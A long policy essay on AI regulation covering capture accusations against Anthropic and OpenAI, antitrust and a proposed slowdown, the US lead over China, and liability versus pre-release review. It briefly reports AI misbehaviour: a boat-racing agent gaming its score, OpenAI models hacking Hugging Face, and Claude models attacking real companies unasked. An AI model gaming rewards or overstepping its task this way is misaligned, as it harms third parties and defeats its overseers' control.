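In his 2023 essay on AI, Andreessen compared people who sincerely fear the technology to the Baptists who supported Prohibition. He compared chief executives to the bootleggers who profited from it, because they would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" with no competition from startups and open-source developers. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a podcast big companies wanted a business in which everyone needed "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which he said was supposed to tame the big banks but left them bigger.

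*The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), written for Andreessen's firm, repeats the argument and adds that more than a thousand small banks have closed since Dodd-Frank. But the law may only have sped up a decline that began decades earlier. The number of American commercial banks had already fallen from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 6,500 in 2010, when the law passed, mainly through mergers.

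Andreessen also called people bootleggers if they receive salaries or grants to "foster AI panic". This is a poor test, because sincere researchers need salaries too. It would also count against an investor whose fund makes money when AI companies grow. Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

### Intention, effect and truth

The accusation of capture usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that companies intend the rules to protect them from competition, that the rules would do so, and that the dangers behind the rules are false or exaggerated. Andreessen made all three when he warned against a protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk" (quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*).

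A rule can protect large companies even if they never wanted it. Google gained from Europe's privacy law, at least for a while, but that doesn't show Google was behind the law. A company can also seek protection and not get it, for example if it supports licensing to keep startups out but Congress exempts them.

A danger can be real even if the company warning about it has selfish motives. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them while expecting to sell the substitutes. A company can also sincerely fear a danger that doesn't exist, and the rule it asks for may then do harm.

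*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a good rule that a company persuades Congress to adopt isn't capture, even if the company profits. Critics who call a testing law capture therefore have to show that it would be bad for the public, which depends partly on whether the dangers are real. They can't then use the charge of capture as evidence that the dangers are imaginary.

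### The quarrel of October 2025

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. On October 13, 2025, he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He recalled being frightened as a child by shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. He said that people who turn the light on AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

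Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of awareness of its situation, at times acting as though it knew it was a tool. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei had written about an AI agent in a boat-racing game. The agent kept driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought today's language models had the same basic problem. AI was also starting to write parts of the code used to build its successors.

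His requests were modest compared with his imagery. He urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems, but he did not ask for licences.

Sacks responded the next day, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (both quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

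Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine. He argued that such rules could help avoid the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation that nuclear power had faced.

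Amodei (2025) answered Sacks a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 applied only to the largest companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller ones. He added that damaging startups would make "no sense" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that Amodei met administration officials and senators that December to repair relations.

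Sacks had a point about Clark's language. Clark said he was sure the pile of clothes was "coming to life", and a model that sometimes seems to recognise its own situation is weak evidence for such a strong image. But Clark also wrote that his policy views did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. And a company that spreads fear to capture regulation should ask for protection from competitors, whereas Clark asked for disclosure, which would make Anthropic reveal more and would not keep anyone out of the market.

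The charge that Anthropic caused the "frenzy" of state regulation is weaker. McCune counts more than 1,000 AI bills across the states and Congress, and many deal with subjects that have little to do with Anthropic, such as deepfakes or hiring software. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that the company was behind the states' interest in regulation.

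Amodei's reply also overstated his case in places. Smaller frontier developers are exempt only from SB 53's heavier duties. His argument about customers is persuasive for startups that build products on Claude, but less so for startups that want to train a competing model.

### Which rules did the companies support?

A company risks little by calling for regulation in general. Its response to a particular bill is better evidence of its motives, especially if the bill would bind the company itself.

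Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known call for licensing in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He wanted to exempt smaller and open-source projects below that level. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the leading model. The licence would have bound OpenAI, but it would also have made it harder for others to catch up, so it was reasonable to wonder about the motive.

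OpenAI didn't pursue this barrier for long. A month after the hearing, Time reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's testing bill. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI said it could "live with" SB 53, but only after the bill had passed, according to The Decoder.

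If OpenAI had wanted licences to keep competitors out, it should have wanted them more in 2025, when it had more money and far more competitors. Instead, it supported strict rules when they were a distant idea but resisted them when they were close to being adopted. The public record is consistent with two explanations. OpenAI may have hoped that a mild federal law would prevent stricter ones. Its 2026 blueprint fits this explanation, since it combines tests that cannot block a release with a federal override of state laws. Alternatively, Altman may have changed his mind about what would work.

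Anthropic's record is more consistent, but it has also tried to soften rules. In 2024 it asked California to remove the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes Anthropic had requested, the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

| Rule | Company's position | What it would have meant for the company |
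|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | OpenAI proposed it | It would need a licence that it could lose |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI opposed it | Safety tests and possible lawsuits |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic sought changes, then gave cautious support | Safety tests and possible lawsuits |
| SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI accepted it after it passed | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic supported it before it passed | The same, though it already published a safety plan |
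| Federal tests without a veto, 2026 | OpenAI proposed them | Possible embarrassment, but control over its releases |
| Federal tests with a veto, 2026 | Anthropic proposed them | The government could block its models |

A rule can help a company it binds, for example by costing its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". If SB 53 cost Anthropic $1 million because it already did most of what the law requires, but cost a less careful competitor $10 million, Anthropic would gain an advantage even if the dangers were imaginary. But a $9 million difference is very little to companies with billions in revenue, and hardly worth a quarrel with the White House.

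Anthropic's support for a veto is better evidence of sincerity, because a veto could stop it from releasing a product. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about blocking competitors. If a company that cares mainly about safety would support a veto over its own models 60 per cent of the time, and one that cares mainly about blocking competitors would do so 20 per cent of the time, Anthropic's support should raise the observer's estimate that it cares mainly about safety from 50 to 75 per cent. The estimate should not change if the observer thinks both kinds of company are equally likely to support a veto, perhaps because a clever company would expect to influence the testers.

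Anthropic's lobbying budget is less informative, because spending shows that a company wanted influence but not what it wanted to do with it. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, almost three times as much as in the quarter before. It also reports that OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025.

### Would capture make the rules too strict or too weak?

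Andreessen worries that captured rules would be too strict for small companies, but most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or to none at all. The researchers conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and policy specialists in early 2024. In 15 of the interviews, experts described industry setting the agenda for policymakers, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Their examples of weakening included attempts to raise the compute thresholds in Europe's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

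Most of these experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and Altman. But the sample of experts was small, and none of them then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. People at a startup might have worried more about strict rules.

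Regulatory capture can happen without bad intentions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that frightened lawmakers who know little about a technology will seek advice from the companies that know the most about it, which have their own interests. This is a good argument for giving the government its own technical experts. The same problem arises with deregulation, since lawmakers will probably ask the same companies whether a rule would cripple the industry.

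*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. It identified 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them. The claims that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

These are largely the arguments that Sacks and Andreessen make, so the study seems to support the same accusation against them. But a company can repeat an argument out of self-interest and still be right. Rules sometimes stifle innovation, as the history of drug approval shows. Treating that claim as a sign of capture repeats Andreessen's mistake of treating warnings about AI as a sign of capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

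*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible way regulatory capture could happen, which is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

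This makes it less likely that companies capture agencies through written comments alone, but it doesn't cover private meetings, campaign donations or jobs for former officials. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what one group wanted without that group having captured the regulator.

### The critics' own interests

The same questions apply to the people who accuse Anthropic. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI in 2025, after he had sold or agreed to sell many of his holdings. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest.

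Gizmodo gives a smaller example. In July 2025 Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for government contractors, raised $22 million from Craft Ventures, Sacks's firm. Vultron's announcement mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130 days a year allowed for his type of appointment.

Sacks therefore had a financial interest in the AI industry's success while he was shaping the policy that governed it. This is a good reason to want more disclosure from advisers, but it doesn't make his prediction about queues at a licensing office any less accurate. Gizmodo criticizes Sacks rather than his argument when it says his complaints about capture "ring entirely hollow" because of his own position.

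McCune says his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, built its policy programme to defend startups against established companies and the advocacy groups they fund, though he doesn't name any of those groups. He also wants every regulator of new technology to include people who have helped build companies. Such people would bring useful knowledge, but Wei and colleagues list shared backgrounds between officials and industry among the factors that make capture more likely.

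Both camps also spend money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues also name Mark Zuckerberg as a founder, but his company, Meta, set up separate committees. According to Gizmodo, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new pro-AI super PACs by October 2025. One of Leading the Future's early targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

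In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both networks back Republicans as well as Democrats, so the Democrats' victory in November doesn't show which network spent more effectively. Brockman's role is particularly awkward for OpenAI because the company asks Congress for compulsory testing while its president helps fund a campaign against a sponsor of one of the few binding safety laws in the country. Brockman gave the money personally and may simply prefer federal rules to state ones, as OpenAI does. Still, voters who hear both messages can reasonably ask which one the company would fight harder for.

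### A safety agreement or a cartel?

In September 2026 the dispute moved from lobbying to antitrust law. The leaders of several AI companies had publicly supported slowing the development of frontier models. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so competitors could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

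Constantin reports that Sacks did not object to a voluntary slowdown, but told the companies not to pretend that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

A safety agreement and a cartel can look similar from outside. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion if both released a new model now. If only one released, it would earn $13 billion and the other $5 billion. Each would do better by releasing, whatever the other did, so neither would wait without an agreement. If both waited and earned $9 billion each, each would give up $1 billion, presumably to reduce a danger. But if waiting let them spend less on chips and keep prices high, they might earn $12 billion each, and the agreement would be profitable even if there were no danger.

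Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the truth. Training a frontier model costs so much that a slower race could well raise profits, so Sacks's suspicion is plausible. But American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, while he seemed to recommend an agreement between competitors, which carries much more legal risk. If he meant that each company should stop on its own, the first to stop would lose customers to the other.

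A safety motive would not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous designs, but the court would not accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. Amodei therefore had reason to want a waiver before any detailed talks.

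On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, so the subscribers will probably need evidence beyond public statements, such as private messages about release dates. Their case would be stronger if the companies had all delayed similar models at the same time.

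A full antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Most of the experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, let companies share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour while forbidding them to discuss prices or launch dates. This would help with common safety problems, but companies still could not agree to slow down.

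A law that set the pace for every company would make a waiver unnecessary, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement among themselves. They are also free to ask for such a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign by railroads that wanted laws against their competitors in trucking, much like the campaigns Stigler later studied. The Court held that companies don't break antitrust law by asking for legislation, even if they hope it will ruin a competitor.

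## Would review before release cost the United States its lead over China?

Congress can slow all American developers, but not Chinese ones. In June 2026 David Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Two months later, in the post where he compared an AI regulator to a DMV, he added that China "will not adopt the same constraints".

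This argument holds only if the lead is short, review would slow American developers enough to matter, and China does not place a similar burden on its own companies. Losing the lead must also be worse than the dangers that review would reduce. Many safety-first people accept some of this. Amodei, for example, fears that authoritarian states could build the most powerful systems first, and he has long wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

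### How long is the lead?

Most Western estimates are close to Sacks's. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that experts generally put the lead at around six months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In November, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

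NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains how the government's testers reached an estimate of eight months that spring. They treated AI models like students taking the same exam. Each model has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability by fitting a formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, then compared when American and Chinese models had reached the same ability. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had a 50 per cent chance of solving. The tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate of the gap is more credible because it picked its tests before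 seeing any results, and some of them were not public.

Other measures make the lead look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reports a performance gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. These figures can fit with a lead of several months, because strong models all do well on easier tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on difficult hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71 per cent.

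Even an estimate in months depends on the method. Companies release models at intervals, and the scores rarely match exactly, so a researcher can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it, or fit smooth trends to both countries' results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting trends. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index in October. OpenAI had released Astra in September, so this comparison gives a gap of less than two months, although three other models still ranked above Moonshot's.

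The gap is wider in hacking, the ability that most worries Washington. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an earlier Moonshot model. Part of it tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

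By late November the American lead seemed to be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and Parekh thought the lead was growing from between three and six months to nine.

### How much of the lead would a review use up?

If a review stopped all progress at American companies while Chinese companies carried on, it would use up these shares of the lead:

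| Length of lead | 30-day review | 60-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 9 months | 11% | 22% | 33% |

The loss would also recur with each new generation of models. With two generations a year, 30-day reviews would shorten the lead by two months annually, so a seven-month lead would be gone in three and a half years. With 90-day reviews, it would be gone in 14 months.

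But a review of release doesn't have to stop development. While officials test a model, the developer can use it internally, including to write code, and can train its successor. The company loses sales, some of which would have paid for chips, and waits longer to learn how customers use the model. These losses are much smaller than those from a complete halt.

OpenAI's blueprint would work this way. Amodei's November plan is more vulnerable to Sacks's objection, because its 60-to-90-day wait is meant to slow research inside companies. Some of the loss in the table would therefore be intentional.

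Estimates of the lead could also exaggerate how much a review would shrink it. Researchers usually date a model from its release, so a 30-day review would take a month off the measured lead even if American companies' internal models were as far ahead as before. Chinese developers who learn from American models' answers would also have to wait longer for access.

American companies have already delayed some of their own work. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn. Anthropic's six-week postponement is longer than a 30-day review. The estimates from late 2026 show no sign that OpenAI's pause ended the United States' lead, although the U.S. government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to keep up.

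### China's own rules before release

China has required checks before release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must assess the chatbot's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can demand changes before it accepts the filing.

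The assessment is mostly about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as copyright infringement
- violations of personal rights, such as privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

The company writes at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

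A model with exceptional hacking skills could pass all of these tests. The standard lists concerns about malware, biological weapons and systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for them. The Chinese process therefore omits most of the tests that American safety-first proposals would require.

China's review before release can be slow. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process had taken months. By March 2025 the Chinese regulator had registered 346 services.

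Sacks is right that China has no equivalent of the tests Amodei wants. But Chinese companies must satisfy an official before they can offer a chatbot at home, and they still stayed within months of the American frontier. The Chinese rules exempt research and internal use, so a company can keep developing models while it waits. An American rule limited to release would also allow this. The comparison is less reassuring about a rule that also slowed training, because China's filing system doesn't do that. As Kahn points out, China also has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

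### Chips and distillation

Access to chips probably affects the lead more than a month of testing would. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, and that the gap is growing. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the best American ones. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, but that power is of limited use for AI without chips.

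Chinese developers have coped partly by smuggling American chips and renting them in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for large-scale Chinese access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay each generation by at least six months, while a 30-day review would delay an American company's by one month.

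Chip controls are therefore a stronger tool for protecting the lead than exempting American models from tests. Yet Sacks defended Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, partly because he thought the sales would take customers away from Huawei, China's main AI chip maker. The sales may help the American chip industry, but they also give Chinese AI developers more computing power.

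The other main aid to Chinese developers is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the useful answers. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The method is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

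An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, says distillation saves a company a significant part, but not all, of the work of training. He notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation but does not prove it, because the internet contains a great deal of text that Claude wrote.

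Chinese developers have had mixed results since the American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because of those defences, according to a source in The Business Times. But Moonshot still improved Kimi. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cites this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and relays Moonshot's explanation that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from a new design. The counterexample is imperfect because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot might have collected American models' answers before the defences improved. Even so, distillation seems to explain some but not all of China's progress.

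### Why American companies use Chinese models

Even if American laboratories stay ahead, American businesses may build their products on Chinese models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that year that 20 to 30 per cent of startups used open models and that about 80 per cent of those used Chinese ones. That comes to 16 to 24 per cent of all startups, though the estimate was one investor's impression and not a survey.

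Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with similar skill on these tasks, cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Cheap American models are more competitive. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test. The largest Chinese models are also no longer so cheap. Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips, and its developer, Moonshot, charges more for it than some versions of the American flagships cost.

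Critics of review think it would push more companies towards Chinese models. If review delayed or blocked an American open-weight model, a startup could download a Chinese one the same day. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they argued that such restrictions would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China.

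This objection is strong against a licence that few American open-weight models could get, but weaker against a short test of closed frontier models, because companies were already choosing Chinese models for their price when no such test existed. Congress could apply the same safety rules to American cloud companies that host Chinese models. That would protect American developers from unequal treatment, but startups would lose some of their cheapest options, and people could still run smaller models privately.

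Sacks also opposes such restrictions. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, he argues that an American company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending data to China, so the model is no longer really Chinese. He has a point about data, though a downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws. But the more harmless these models are, the less the United States loses when American companies use them, which weakens this part of the case against review.

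### Defence, diplomacy and the danger of a race

Exempting models built for national security could protect military strength. Kahn raises this possibility but thinks it is probably a bad idea, and Buterin, who fears military AI most, would presumably agree. An exemption would also do little for commercial AI, on which armed forces increasingly rely. Kahn adds that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly, so safety rules and strategic competition can coexist. But the government paid for its nuclear weapons directly, whereas AI development depends on private companies selling new models every few months.

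The lead can also make it easier to be cautious. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It found that the gap in hacking skill had shrunk to four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders can use a review period in the same way if they have early access to the model.

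Racing to preserve the lead has its own danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI. A team can move faster by skipping precautions. If two teams know each other's strength, the leader takes only as much care as it can without being overtaken:

chance of a safe outcome = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

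The lead is the amount of safety that the second team would have to give up to catch up. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of a safe outcome is 30 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles that chance to 60 per cent.

Now suppose a law forces the leader to take enough precautions for an 80 per cent chance of safety. The second team can then win with a chance of safety just under 50 per cent. A disaster is less likely than before, but the second team wins. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on everything else. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas countries that fall behind in AI have so far been able to catch up.

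An agreement with China could reduce both the enmity between the two countries and the competitive disadvantage of review. If both held back new models for 30 days, neither would lose ground to the other. But when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Volz and Metz reported low expectations of a serious accord. Even narrower talks in July, about distillation, had ended without concrete commitments from China, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. Each government could easily see whether the other's companies had released a model but would struggle to tell whether they were using one internally, which is how a country could gain most by cheating.

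## Could liability and rules on use replace approval before release?

A lawsuit doesn't delay a release, so a country that relied on its courts could discourage dangerous AI without giving up any of its lead over China. David Sacks made this case in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay people injured by their defective products. According to Constantin, Sacks thinks this law and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

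In a September 14 interview reported by Bloomberg, Sacks said companies have a basic duty to make safe products and should not seek exemptions from antitrust or liability law in return. He agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and often fought the technology industry. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) describes her call to enforce existing laws against AI companies. Sacks would also accept some transparency and audit standards if the auditors had no ties to the companies.

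Liability has advantages over an approval office. A regulator has to decide in advance which dangers to test for, but a court can deal with one that nobody expected. Liability also lets the developer, which knows its model best, choose the precautions. A small company whose models harm nobody pays very little.

Market pressure protects an AI company's customers, but it does much less to protect strangers whom criminals attack using the company's models. Josh Marshall, who founded Talking Points Memo and dislikes Sacks, agrees with him that liability is a key issue. Marshall sees the past 25 years of Big Tech as largely a history of companies leaving others to bear their costs.

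### Punishing harmful use

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the law to punish people who do harm with AI, not regulate how models are developed. Fraud is illegal whether or not someone uses a chatbot to commit it. According to a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, rules about how engineers build models burden startups without helping to convict the person who committed the fraud. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* asks for more money and expertise for the agencies that enforce existing laws. It also proposes that courts presume a user is liable if the user's prompt led to something illegal. The presumption would no longer apply if the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing.

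The firm fears that developers who were liable for their users' crimes would severely limit what their products can do. Its example is an app that refuses illegal requests but can be manipulated into answering them after repeated attempts. The provider might have to block whole subjects to bring that risk close to zero, which would make the app less useful to everyone. Developers of open-weight models can't control downloaded copies at all, so they might stop publishing the models.

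Punishing users works when the authorities can find them and they have something to lose. An employer that uses AI to reject older applicants can be found and made to pay damages. But a ransomware gang may live in a country that won't extradite it, and a lawsuit probably won't deter someone prepared to release a pathogen. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone will almost certainly misuse any widely available product. In the Claude break-ins of 2026, the people running the models had not asked for attacks on real companies, so there was no criminal user to punish.

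The same post argues that making a company liable is different from banning its product. It gives the example of a steam railway whose sparks might set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway has to pay for burned crops, it can either fit equipment to catch the sparks or run as before and pay for the occasional fire, whichever is cheaper. But it will make the right choice only if it expects to pay for all the damage a fire causes.

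### When do lawsuits work better than rules?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four conditions that should determine the choice between lawsuits and advance regulation. The last column applies them to frontier AI.

| Condition | Favours liability | Favours regulation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The government knows more | Developers know their models, and governments know more about weapons and enemies |
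| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm exceeds what the company has | Developers can pay for most accidents but not a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims usually sue | Victims can't trace the harm, or each loses too little to sue | It depends on whether anyone can connect the harm to a model |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare and there are many companies to inspect | Harm is common, or there are few companies to inspect | There are few developers, but testing them is expensive |

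Shavell thought that societies had mostly chosen sensibly in leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment directly. By his conditions, Sacks is right about a large share of the harm that AI does. A company that sells a faulty medical chatbot knows more about it than officials do, can probably pay the injured patients, and will be sued by them. An engineered pandemic does not meet all the conditions, because the company responsible could not pay for the harm and perhaps could not be traced.

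### Harm that a company can't pay for

Shavell worked out the effect of limited assets in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Society is best off when a company chooses the level of care that minimises

cost of care + chance of accident × harm.

A company that faces only lawsuits will instead minimise

cost of care + chance of accident × chance of being sued × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller).

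Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the company can pay at most $100 billion. Even if victims are certain to sue and win, the company will weigh only a tenth of the harm. A $500 million precaution that cuts the chance of the accident from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent would save society $1 billion on average. It would save the company only $100 million, so the company would not buy it. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the company's saving would fall to $50 million.

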